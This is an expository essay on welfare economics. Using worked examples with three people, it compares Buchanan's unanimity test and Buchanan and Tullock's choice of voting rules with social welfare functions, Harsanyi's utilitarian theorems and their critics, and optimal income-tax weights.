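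Many other payments would also win everyone's agreement. If Ann paid 55 and Ben 25, Cal would receive 80, and the net gains would be 5, 5 and 40. Buchanan accepted that the order in which economists present proposals can affect which one people adopt, but he held that economists had no authority to prefer one acceptable package to another. An economist who maximises the sum of logs would prefer the package that gives Cal more. Bergson and Samuelson wanted a social welfare function to make this sort of choice, while Buchanan left it to the parties to bargain, whatever their bargaining power.

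### Why no payment can rescue the transfer

To win Ann's vote for the transfer, somebody would have to give back the 100 that it takes from her. Cal receives only 60 and can pay her no more than that. Ben, who gets nothing from the scheme, has no reason to contribute. Ann would still be 40 short, because payments among the three can't replace the money that the scheme has lost.

The scheme would fail even if Cal received the full 100, because he would have to return all of it to win Ann's consent. Among people who care only about their own incomes, no pure redistribution can pass Buchanan's test, however much it would add to the sum of logs.

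Buchanan did not assume that people are so selfish. He pointed out that they give to charity, and that the rich might vote for a progressive tax to pay for social services even though it lowered their incomes. He also adopted the economist William Baumol's argument that people may be willing to give only if others in their position give too, so a tax can win support where voluntary giving would fail. If Ann would rather have 900 while Cal has 160 than have 1,000 while Cal has 100, she will vote for the transfer without needing compensation.

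Suppose Ann votes against the transfer. Her vote shows that it does not benefit everyone in their own judgement, but its supporters never claimed that it did. Buchanan held that an economist, as a scientist, has nothing to say about changes that leave the losers uncompensated. The economist could still argue for such a change as a citizen, so long as he said openly that he was relying on his own values. The conclusion that the government would be wrong to take Ann's money still requires Buchanan's moral premise against imposing a ranking on others, and her vote is not evidence for that premise.

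### Which changes need consent

In 1943 the economist George Stigler objected that a strict rule of compensation would require society to pay burglars to stop burgling. Buchanan replied that even thieves probably agree with having laws against theft, and that people who knowingly break an existing law have no claim to compensation. He applied his test only to deliberate collective changes in the law. A government should therefore compensate those who lose when it withdraws a long-standing legal exemption, but it owes nothing to a monopoly it prosecutes under existing law.

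Buchanan also ruled out compensation for losses caused by new inventions and changes in taste. If a better shop opens next door and Cal loses 40, nobody owes him anything. Buchanan thought that trying to compensate every such loss would destroy the market, which works by rewarding people who correctly guess what others will want. So Cal has a claim to payment if he loses customers because of a vote, but not if he loses them to a rival.

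This approach has odd results, most clearly in Buchanan's example of a power station whose smoke damages nearby homes. The economist would propose taxing the residents to compensate the owners for cutting the smoke. The victims would pay the polluter because the law has so far allowed the owners to pollute. If the law had already forbidden the smoke, the owners would receive nothing. Similarly, Buchanan thought the economist should propose abolishing a tariff and compensating the protected industry with taxes on the people who would gain from cheaper imports.

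Like Wicksell, Buchanan would accept near-unanimity, so that a few unreasonable people could not block a change that benefited everyone. He insisted that the economist identify such people by their general conduct, not by their opposition to a particular measure. He also thought that political discussion changes what people want, so the economist should try to predict what reasonable people would accept after talking it over.

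Both allowances weaken Buchanan's claim that his economist is ethically neutral, because somebody has to decide who counts as unreasonable, a decision that strict unanimity makes unnecessary. An economist who has spent a year on a proposal may not be the best judge of the people who reject it.

### Choosing a voting rule

Three years later, in *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock turned to constitutional choice, the choice of rules for making later decisions. In a note to the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* (available on Econlib), they acknowledge that Buchanan "did not fully appreciate the constitutional problem" when he wrote the 1959 paper. People might want everyone to agree on the rules, yet accept rules under which some of them lose particular votes. The book is an early work of modern contractarianism, the view that rules are justified by the agreement of those who live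 under them.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock imagined a person choosing how many votes a group should need to pass a decision. They divided the costs he can expect into two kinds. Other people's actions impose external costs on him, such as a tax for a road he doesn't want. Decision-making costs come from his own part in reaching agreement, and are mostly time and haggling.

External costs are highest if any one member can commit the whole group to a decision. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* gives the example of a town that repairs a street whenever a resident asks, and pays for it through a tax on all. Suppose the town has ten residents, and a repair costs 100 but is worth 30 to the person who asks for it. His share of the tax is 10, so he asks. If all ten residents do this, each pays 100 in tax for a repair worth 30 to him. The more votes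 a decision needs, the fewer decisions will go against any given person. If every decision needs everyone's vote, he can block any that would hurt him, and his expected external costs fall to zero.

Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise as the rule gets closer to unanimity. If six votes out of ten are enough and one member of a coalition demands too much, the others can approach somebody else. Requiring more votes leaves fewer replacements. With unanimity there are none, so each voter has what the book calls "a monopoly of an essential resource", his consent, and can hold out for most of the gains.

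*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, compares this with a market. A buyer who haggles over an ordinary loaf of bread gets nowhere, because he and the baker can each trade with someone else. People who must all agree on a single policy have no such alternatives, and each has a reason to hide how much he wants it. The chapter mentions towns in which 20 per cent of the property owners in an area could block an exception to the zoning rules. An exception therefore needed the consent of four fifths of the owners, which was far easier to get than the consent of all.

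### A group of ten

The book has diagrams of these costs but no numbers. The functions in this example are invented, and only their general shape comes from Buchanan and Tullock. Suppose a decision in a group of ten needs *k* votes, and one member expects decision-making costs of D(k) = k², which rise faster as the rule gets stricter. Let the external costs be E(k) = 10(10 − k) for ordinary public services such as fire prevention, and a higher E(k) = 16(10 − k) for decisions that could take away people's property. The member wants the *k* that minimises E(k) + D(k).

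| Votes needed (k) | Decision costs | External costs, services | Total, services | External costs, property | Total, property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 91 | 144 | 145 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | **75** | 80 | 105 |
| 6 | 36 | 40 | 76 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | 64 | 20 | 84 | 32 | **96** |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

For services, each further vote required reduces external costs by 10. Requiring a fifth vote adds 9 in decision costs and requiring a sixth adds 11, so the best rule needs five votes. For property, each further vote reduces external costs by 16. Requiring an eighth vote adds 15 in decision costs and requiring a ninth adds 17, so the best rule needs eight votes. If there were no decision costs, only external costs would matter and the member would choose unanimity in both cases. Buchanan and Tullock gave unanimity its special place for this reason, and treated every other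 rule as a compromise made necessary by decision costs.

They saw nothing special about a simple majority and thought a 51 per cent rule hardly better than a 49 per cent one. This goes a little too far, because if five votes out of ten are enough, one half of the group can pass a measure and the other half can repeal it. The group can avoid this by requiring six votes, which raises the total cost from 75 to 76.

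The same figures show when to leave a matter to private action. If private action costs each member 80, public services are worth having only under a rule that needs between three and seven votes, because the total exceeds 80 with fewer or more. For decisions about property, even the best rule costs 96, so the group should leave those to private action. How much people want the government to do therefore depends on how it will make decisions. Buchanan and Tullock credited this insight to Wicksell, who suggested that parliaments might quickly approve, under near-unanimity, spending that could not win even a majority if ordinary taxes funded it.

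### Why everyone might vote for majority rule

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people who choose a constitution don't know which side of future votes they will be on. The rules will last for years, and nobody can tell which issues will come up or who will side with whom. A person who knew that he would always win would want a rule that made winning easy. Since each person instead expects to win sometimes and lose sometimes, he looks for rules that would suit someone whose place in each vote is more or less random. Because everyone is in this position, selfish people may choose the same rules as altruists.

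In the earlier example, the bridge is worth 60, 40 and 20 to the three districts. Under majority rule with equal taxes of 30, they get +30, +10 and −10. If similar projects come up every year and each district expects to be in each of the three positions equally often, it expects an average gain of 10 per project. Under unanimity, the districts would build the same bridges and divide the cost so that everyone gained. The average gain would again be 10, but if haggling cost each district 4 per project, it would fall to 6. All three districts should therefore prefer majority rule, and they could adopt it unanimously.

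Yet every bridge they then build leaves one district 10 worse off, with no compensation. None of these decisions is a Pareto improvement, although everyone agreed to the rule that produced them. Majority rule would also approve the bridge worth 40, 40 and nothing, on which the districts lose an average of 3.33. If they expected many bridges like that one, they would want a stricter rule. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that even the most rational constitution would allow some decisions that fail the Pareto standard. They saw no contradiction in this, because people can reasonably accept a rule that they expect to benefit them overall while knowing that it will sometimes leave them worse off.

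The calculation resembles the utilitarian one because each district adds up gains and losses and takes an average. John Harsanyi had already used a similar choice under uncertainty to defend the utilitarian sum. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that they were making an interpersonal comparison "of a sort", but stressed that the person choosing compares only his own gains from votes he wins with his own losses from votes he loses. He doesn't have to compare Ann's utility with Cal's.

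Buchanan and Tullock also acknowledged that the argument fails when a society is sharply divided by class, race or religion and one side expects to stay dominant. That side's members know how they will fare under majority rule and have no selfish reason to offer the others an equal part in government. In the bridge example, a district that is always in the south's position loses 10 every time and should refuse. They thought that constitutional agreement needs enough movement between groups to keep coalitions from becoming permanent. They also assumed that the first choice of rules would need unanimous consent, because otherwise people would need a rule for choosing the rule, and another rule for choosing that one.

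The two-level theory is much easier for governments to satisfy than the 1959 procedure, which required the swamp's residents to buy the duck shooter's agreement. If he has accepted a constitution with majority rule, they can outvote him and drain the swamp, and he loses 300. People could even agree in advance to decide all drainage and road schemes by adding up the gains and losses in money, since this would save a great deal of haggling. Buchanan would have had little ground to object, though he could still say that the residents had chosen the sum as a convenient rule and that it had no authority over them before then.

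In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that the advantage of their constitutional approach "may be more apparent than real", because it moved the analysis "further away from any operational implications that may be tested empirically". An economist can put a road and a set of payments to a vote and see what happens, but nobody can watch people choose a constitution in ignorance of their future interests. The citizens of most countries were born under rules they never voted on.

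Majority rule also interferes with the original test. If a proposal needs only six votes out of ten, its sponsors have no reason to find out what payment would win over the other four voters. When it passes six to four, an economist cannot tell whether those four could also have gained.

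## The case for maximising social welfare

A bill can pass by six votes to four and still do more harm than good, because the six may each gain a little while the four lose a great deal. Defenders of social welfare functions think a government should try to find out whether a policy would do more good than harm before adopting it. Most of them accept welfarism, the view that we should judge policies only by the welfare levels they give to individuals.

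### Ranking without a collective mind

Buchanan suspected anyone who ranked whole societies of treating society as one large person, but a single voter can make such a ranking without doing so. Suppose Ben, who neither gains nor loses from the transfer, has to vote on it. He considers what Ann would lose and Cal would gain, and decides that the transfer would make things better. He has now ranked two states of society, and if he ranks the others consistently, a Bergson–Samuelson function can represent his ranking without assuming that society has a mind of its own. Samuelson thought it "a legitimate exercise of economic analysis" to work out what such a judgement implies, whether or not the economist shares it.

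The second argument is that most policies have losers, so a government that never weighs gains against losses can hardly do anything. Refusing to weigh them also has consequences, since Cal then stays at 100. According to Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, the economist Clifford Hildreth argued in 1953 that colleagues who wanted to go beyond the Pareto principle could not do so without comparing people's satisfactions. He thought the real issue was "what sorts of interpersonal comparisons are we willing to make". Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also holds that questions of distribution require these comparisons and defends them partly by appealing to common sense.

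Third, a government that approves policies that make some people worse off is already using weights, and it is better to write them down. If it approves the transfer, which costs Ann 100 and gives Cal 60, it values a unit of Cal's income at no less than 1.67 units of Ann's. If the next week it approves a fee that costs Cal 10 and saves Ann 12, it values a unit of Cal's income at no more than 1.2 units of Ann's. These valuations conflict, and if they are written down, a critic can ask the minister to explain the difference.

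Hidden weights are harder to challenge than stated ones. Manski discusses a 2015 review of criminal-justice policy by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who point out that adding up what people would pay for protection can favour moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one. Using money as the measure gives rich people's safety more weight without anyone having to say so.

### An equal chance of being anyone

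The arguments so far do not favour any particular function. The best-known arguments for choosing the sum come from John Harsanyi (1920–2000), a Hungarian-born economist who later shared a Nobel prize for work on game theory. He published the first in a short note, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). Mongin and Pivato illustrate the idea in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018) by imagining a poor man who is asked how a country should distribute income. If he favours the poor, nobody can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. If he did not know whether he was rich or poor, nobody could suspect him of looking after himself.

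Harsanyi therefore imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of being each of their members. Under the standard theory of rational gambling, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, this person should maximise expected utility, found by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. In a society of n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of being each person, so the expected utility is the average of the members' utilities. For a population of fixed size, the society with the highest average also has the highest sum.

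Suppose the chooser thinks an even chance of 100 or 400 is exactly as good as a certain 200. The logarithm of income fits this preference, since log 200 is halfway between log 100 and log 400. If the logarithm fits his other choices too, he values an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cal as things stand about as much as a certain income of 342. The transfer raises that figure to 386, and the road lowers it to 301. He therefore favours the transfer and opposes the road, even if he has no sympathy for Cal.

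A bolder chooser might care only about his average income, which is 500 now, 517 with the road and 487 with the transfer, so he would build the road. A very cautious one would consider little besides Cal's position and come close to maximin. Mongin and Pivato credit Prasanta Pattanaik with an early version of this objection, which is that different attitudes to risk lead to different social welfare functions and impartiality does not determine which attitude to adopt.

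The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 to using probabilities here. He thought people who knew nothing about their place in society should choose by maximin, which means picking the option with the best worst outcome. One could answer that the equal probabilities express the ethical idea that everyone counts equally. Mongin and Pivato think this answer defeats the argument's purpose, which was to derive an ethical conclusion from ignorance with as few ethical assumptions as possible.

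Harsanyi's mature version, from 1977, also covers people with different tastes. The chooser now has an equal chance of living in Ann's position with Ann's preferences, in Ben's with Ben's, and so on. The argument has three assumptions:

- The chooser's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over all such gambles.
- One social prospect is better than another exactly when the chooser would prefer it with an equal chance of being anyone.
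- When the chooser imagines being a particular person, he accepts that person's own preferences, which also satisfy the axioms.

Together, these assumptions imply that social welfare is W = (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n, where each U represents one person's preferences among risky prospects. But the chooser has to give up all his own tastes, and it is then unclear who is choosing. He must also compare being one person with being another, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can imagine being Cleopatra or Shakespeare in enough detail to do this.

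Ann knows that she is Ann, whereas Buchanan and Tullock's voters are actually uncertain about which future votes they will win. Harsanyi can tell Ann that she would have chosen the transfer if she had not known who she was, and this may persuade her that the transfer is fair, but she has not consented to it.

### The 1955 theorem

In Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the second argument does without the imaginary chooser. It concerns an observer, who may be an official or an ordinary citizen, judging prospects for society. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The assumptions are again three:

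- Each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
- The observer respects the Pareto principle, which here also requires him to be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is.

One common version has four axioms. A person can compare any two prospects. If he ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, he ranks A at least as high as C. If he prefers A to B, he also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same chance of C (economists call this independence). And if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B when it is low enough.

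Harsanyi proved that the observer's ranking must then take the form

W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs almost no algebra. Ann and Cal each have a utility scale that runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The observer's scale is 0 when both have their worst outcome and 1 when both have their best. The observer's value is *w* when Ann has her best outcome and Cal his worst, and *v* when Cal has his best and Ann her worst. The task is to find the observer's value for an outcome *X* that gives Ann a utility of *a* and Cal a utility of *c*.

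1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives X and tails gives both people their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann *a* and Cal his worst, while tails gives Cal *c* and Ann her worst. Ann has a half chance of *a* and a half chance of 0 in both tosses, so she is indifferent. Cal is indifferent for the same reason. By the Pareto principle, so is the observer.
2. Ann finds a utility of *a* exactly as good as a gamble with probability *a* of her best and otherwise her worst. If Cal has his worst either way, only Ann is affected, so the observer must agree with her. The observer therefore values the outcome "Ann at *a*, Cal at his worst" at *a* × w. By the same reasoning, "Cal at *c*, Ann at her worst" has the value *c* × v.
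3. The first toss is worth half of W(X), because tails is worth 0. The second is worth half of *a*w plus half of *c*v. The two are equal, so W(X) = w*a* + v*c*.

The same tosses show a problem with applying maximin to each outcome and then taking the average. The second toss always leaves somebody at 0, while the first has a one-half chance of leaving nobody there. An observer who uses maximin this way therefore prefers the first toss, although neither Ann nor Cal cares which one the government uses.

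The proof assumes that the government could give Ann any of her outcomes while giving Cal any of his. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi stated this assumption explicitly only in 1992, and that a version of the theorem with less tidy weights holds without it. Harsanyi's third argument, which originated with Marcus Fleming, does not involve risk. It assumes that when two outcomes differ only for certain people, everyone else's situation does not affect which is better.

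Buchanan could accept the Pareto assumption, since it makes the observer defer to unanimous preferences. Harsanyi defended it in terms close to Buchanan's, saying that it left no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state". Buchanan would reject the second assumption if it means that society itself must have consistent preferences. It is harder to reject if the observer is Ben deciding how to vote. If Ben is consistent about risk and respects unanimous preferences, he has to judge policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. In Buchanan's view, that still would not entitle Ben to make Ann pay for the transfer.

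### Where the weights come from

The theorem allows the weights to be unequal. If we measure Ann's utility on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was and nothing else changes. To get equal weights on a common scale, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if we can tell when two people are equally well off, which Robbins doubted.

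Harsanyi replied to such doubts that a rational observer has to act *as if* he could compare people's gains. Someone who bets consistently acts as if he assigned a probability to each horse, even when he lacks the evidence to calculate one. Likewise, an observer who ranks policies consistently acts as if he had weighed Ann's utility against Cal's. Nobody who meets Harsanyi's conditions can therefore avoid the comparison, but the argument doesn't show that Robbins's visitor has the wrong weights.

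The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights could also change whenever people's preferences did, which is odd if the weights are meant to express a fixed ethical view. Mongin (1994) answered with a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of preferences and keeps the weights the same across all of them.

### Diamond's fair lottery

In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that the observer's preferences satisfy independence. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that Ann and Cal both need. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. If the observer thinks it equally good to give the dose to Ann or to Cal, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Most people think tossing a coin is fairer, because it gives Cal a chance.

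| Policy | Heads (Ann, Cal) | Tails (Ann, Cal) | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Toss a coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Toss for both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

In the bottom row, a further puzzle from the philosopher John Broome, the coin decides whether both people are cured or neither is. Each has the same half chance of a cure as in the middle row, and they also end up equal, so an egalitarian might like this option best. The utilitarian sum is 1 in every row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it seems quite hard to construct a criterion that ranks the options as these intuitions suggest.

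Public practice gives Diamond some support. Manski lists random tax audits, calls for jury service and the American draft lottery for the Vietnam war as policies that people have accepted even though similar people end up being treated differently. Harsanyi was not persuaded and maintained that social decisions should satisfy the same axioms as individual ones.

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, gives a more flexible reply, which treats the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the dose because the doctor likes her" are then different outcomes, and Cal, who loses in both, may prefer the first. A weighted sum can therefore favour the coin toss without violating independence. This seems the right reply if people do care about procedures, but the more an economist may include in an outcome, the less the axioms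 rule out.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose a dam would cost Ann and Cal 10 each. It would also move 50 from Cal to Ann in a wet year and 50 from Ann to Cal in a dry year. Ann is 80 per cent sure of a wet year, so she expects to gain 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 20. Cal is 80 per cent sure of a dry year, so he also expects to gain 20. Both therefore want the dam, even though it would leave them 20 worse off in total in either kind of year.

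An observer who adds up their money must oppose the dam, but the Pareto principle requires him to support it. Mongin proved in 1995 that this conflict is general. When two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, no observer can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and also respect all their unanimous preferences, except in a degenerate case. A welfarist can respond by deferring to people's tastes but not their forecasts, and using the best available probabilities, though somebody must then decide which probabilities are best. The example is also awkward for Buchanan, because the dam would pass his unanimity test.

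### The Sen–Weymark objection

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recall that economists at first praised Harsanyi's two theorems as path-breaking, but Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. Sen's most influential objection, which John Weymark later developed, is that the numbers Harsanyi adds up may not measure welfare.

Suppose Ann prefers a certain 500 to an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must then rise more between 0 and 500 than between 500 and 1,000. This may be because the first 500 benefits her more than the second, or because both benefit her equally and she dislikes risk. A utilitarian wants to add up how much people benefit, but Ann's choice does not show which explanation is right.

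Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference between summing utilities and summing well-being. Suppose well-being has a definite scale, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 in both outcomes, but total utility is 4.47 in the equal one and 3.16 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and a utilitarian would reject it.

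One reply is that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, which would make utility a linear function of well-being. It would follow that getting 5 units of well-being for certain is no better for someone than an even chance of 10 or none, which Broome finds implausible at first sight.

Greaves gives a bolder reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, where she calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that the word "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as good" was like calling one box twice the size of another without saying whether that meant height or volume. If so, Harsanyi was making an imprecise word precise, not confusing utility with well-being, and he then showed that the utilitarian sum is correct on this reading.

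Her reply rescues Harsanyi's argument, but it also supports Buchanan's early complaint that "social utility" was too vague. Attitudes to risk are only one way to make the term precise. Health economists have used another, asking how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. That method assumes that a life's value is the sum of the value of its years.

Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. Sen's argument shows that these utilities *might* not measure welfare, and some critics have wrongly concluded that they cannot. Further axioms could establish that they do, though economists would have to defend each one. Even without those axioms, Harsanyi's assumptions lead to a formula that adds up some increasing function of each person's utility. If the utilities measure welfare, this justifies weighing Cal's gain against Ann's loss, but it doesn't show that the plain sum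 is the right way to do it.

### Choosing a tax rate

Economists have used social welfare functions most fully in the theory of income tax, where James Mirrlees pioneered the utilitarian approach in 1971. In a simple version, the government takes the same share *t* of everyone's income and pays the revenue back in equal grants. A higher rate moves money from people with high incomes to people with low ones, but it also discourages them from earning. The best rate is

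t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e).

Here *e* is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra pound. The government gives each person a welfare weight, the value it places on one more pound for that person, and these weights average 1 across the population. The term *g* is the average of the same weights when each person is counted in proportion to income. If the rich have low weights, *g* is well below 1.

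Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal earn 1,000, 400 and 100 before tax, and the government gives them weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8. Then g = (0.4 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 400 + 1.8 × 100)/1,500 = 0.6. If e = 0.4, the formula gives a rate of 50 per cent.

We can check this by raising the rate from 50 to 51 per cent. If nobody changed his behaviour, Ann would pay 10 more, Ben 4 and Cal 1, or 15 in all. But people now keep 49 per cent of what they earn instead of 50, a fall of 2 per cent, so incomes fall by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per cent, or 12. The government loses half of that in tax, so it raises only 15 − 6 = 9, enough to give everyone 3. The weighted value of the grants is 3 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 1.8) = 9. The weighted cost of the extra tax is 0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 + 1.8 × 1, which is also 9. This cost leaves out the pay people lose by working less because, for a small change in tax, the time they gain roughly makes up for it.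 The gain equals the loss, so the government cannot improve on 50 per cent.

| Weights for Ann, Ben and Cal | g | Best tax rate when e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.4, 0.8, 1.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0.2 | 67% |

Two politicians who want rates of 33 and 50 per cent can use the formula to find the source of their disagreement. If both accept that *e* = 0.4, they differ over how much a pound matters to Ann and to Cal. They might instead agree on the weights but disagree about how people respond to taxes, which is an empirical question. With *g* = 0.6, lowering *e* from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the best rate from 50 to 67 per cent. Defenders of social welfare functions value this separation of ethics from fact. Someone who thinks Cal's gain can never make up for Ann's loss, because Ann and Cal lead separate lives, will reject every row except the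 first.

### Whose values?

The formula works with any weights, so somebody has to supply them. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, defends the use of social welfare functions but worries that the common ones are "remote from the actual heterogeneous preferences of society". Economists usually assume that people care only about their own consumption and leisure, but experiments show that many also care how others fare. Manski quotes a 2018 survey by Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who found that specialists in optimal taxation probably now regard the utilities in their models as ethical constructs rather than descriptions of what people want. When two other economists wrote that welfare weights capture "society's concerns for fairness", Manski remarked, in line with Buchanan's critique, that they seemed to assume that an outside entity, perhaps a moral philosopher, supplies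 the weights.

Manski gives a model in which people's wider values change the best policy. In a numerical version, a government has enough of a new treatment for half the population, and each person offered it gains 1 unit of utility on average. If people care only about themselves, offering it to half of them raises average utility by 0.5, and the government should do so. But if everyone also dislikes unequal access enough to lose 0.75 units of utility when only half have access, average utility falls by 0.25, and the utilitarian policy is to offer the treatment to nobody.

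Many people will think this a bad reason to withhold a treatment. Fleurbaey explains that economists usually leave out altruism and jealousy so that what people receive does not depend on how kind or spiteful others are. Manski would include all such preferences, and he accepts that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination. His approach makes the function reflect the population's preferences more accurately, but it also gives weight to values few welfarists would want to promote.

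For now, Manski recommends that economists work out the best policy under several assumptions about what people value. In the longer run, he wants them to ask random samples of the public to choose between hypothetical policies. Buchanan also wanted economists to learn people's values from the people themselves, but by putting real proposals to a vote.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet tried in a 2011 book to compare how well off people are without measuring their satisfaction. In the method that comes out best, they ask what fraction of society's whole stock of goods each person would find exactly as good as what he has now. If Ann's answer is a half and Cal's is a tenth, Cal counts as worse off. The method uses only each person's own preferences, much as Bergson and Samuelson had hoped. But combined with some modest-looking requirements, it gives absolute priority to the worse off, so a tiny gain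 to Cal can outweigh a huge loss to Ann.

Adler admires the book he reviews in *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, but he prefers a function that adds up comparable utilities after giving extra weight to people at lower levels. Such a function respects the Pareto principle and lets its user choose how much extra weight to give the worse off. Adler also objects that in Fleurbaey and Maniquet's method, the ranking of two outcomes can depend on the mix of goods society owns. He thinks we should decide which outcomes are better before asking which are feasible.

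Adler's alternative requires a measure of well-being that allows comparisons between people while respecting their different preferences. He has built one from Harsanyi's idea of choosing between whole lives, including each person's tastes, but concedes that neither his measure nor anyone else's is well established.

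## Whether one person's gain can outweigh another's loss

Buchanan would have opposed taking Ann's money without her agreement even if a reliable measure of well-being showed that Cal would gain more from the transfer than Ann would lose. The Fraser Institute's *Ethics and Economics* gives his reasons. A group has no welfare beyond that of its members, and nobody can compare A's utility with B's. Even if somebody could, the fact that B would get more utility from a dollar would not justify taking it from A, any more than A would be justified in enslaving B because A would gain more than B would lose.

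These reasons don't sit easily together. The slavery example supposes that A's gain could exceed B's loss, so a critic who thinks such comparisons are meaningless cannot use it. Someone who objects to the transfer might mean any of four things:

- Nobody enjoys the total. The transfer lowers Ann's log utility by 0.11 and raises Cal's by 0.47, but no one is better off by the difference of 0.36.
- Nobody can compare gains to different people. Ann's 0.11 and Cal's 0.47 are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless number.
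- It is wrong to impose a loss on one person for another's gain. Ann has not agreed to give up her 100, however much good it would do Cal.
- Society has no chooser for whom the trade is rational. One person might sensibly accept a loss of 0.11 to gain 0.47, but here Ann has the loss and Cal has the gain.

### A total that nobody enjoys

Nobody enjoys the total, but this matters less than it first appears to. A flood that kills five people is worse than one that kills a single person, even though none of the five dies five times. In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, the utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) responds to a critic who argued that nobody suffers a five-times-worse outcome when five people die instead of one. Chappell replies that badness does not have to fall within one life to count. Someone who wants fudge or chocolate may lose interest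 in the fudge after eating the chocolate. But someone who cares about five strangers separately wants each of them to live, and the survival of one does not make up for the death of another. The total measures how many of these separate wishes are fulfilled.

In a 2024 *Philosophical Quarterly* paper, Fischer looks for a version of the objection that utilitarians cannot avoid so easily. She points out that utilitarians decide how to act by looking at states of affairs, which often involve more than one person. No single person is in the state "Ann has 900 and Cal has 160". If this is a fault, every Bergson–Samuelson function has it, including maximin, because they all rank such states. Buchanan's test avoids it, since each voter can compare his own position before and after. But the transfer leaves Ben's position unchanged, so that comparison gives him no guidance.

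### Comparing Ann's loss with Cal's gain

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow described a person's utility as a psychic magnitude in that person's mind, and wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add it to another person's. If he was right, the figure of 0.36 is meaningless. Manski contrasts this passage with one from 1978, in which Arrow accepted "the viewpoint of the utilitarians and of welfare economics". There Arrow assumed that each person gets some measure of satisfaction from each state of society, and that these measures determine the social ranking. Manski finds the difference notable, but Arrow did not retract his earlier view, since he accepted the utilitarian one only for the purpose of the 1978 paper.

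Robbins never went as far as Arrow did in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said in 1981 that he thought comparisons of welfare were useful and necessary, and that he had only wanted to make clear that they were value judgements. If they are value judgements, a minister who ranks Cal's gain above Ann's loss is making a coherent comparison, though no scientist could verify it.

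Harsanyi thought that comparisons of different people's satisfaction could be factual. In his 1955 article he observed that people constantly judge each other's satisfaction from what others choose and how they react. If two people behave alike in every observable way, he argued, it is bad science to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. He called this the principle of unwarranted differentiation. It is a good answer to Robbins's visitor, who has no evidence that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from its income. The principle is less useful when people visibly differ, as they usually do. Harsanyi expected psychology to explain such differences, but economists still have no agreed way of correcting for them.

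Rough comparisons are often good enough, however. A nurse who treats a crushed hand before a grazed knee is comparing two people's pain, and few of us think the comparison is meaningless. The transfer raises the sum of logs as long as a unit of Ann's utility counts for less than about 4.5 units of Cal's (0.4700 divided by 0.1054). The road lowers the sum as long as Ann's and Ben's units count for less than about 3.9 of Cal's. So an economist who accepts the logarithm, but is confident only that nobody's capacity for satisfaction is more than three times anyone else's, can still favour the transfer and oppose the road. Amartya Sen developed a general theory of such partial comparisons in 1970.

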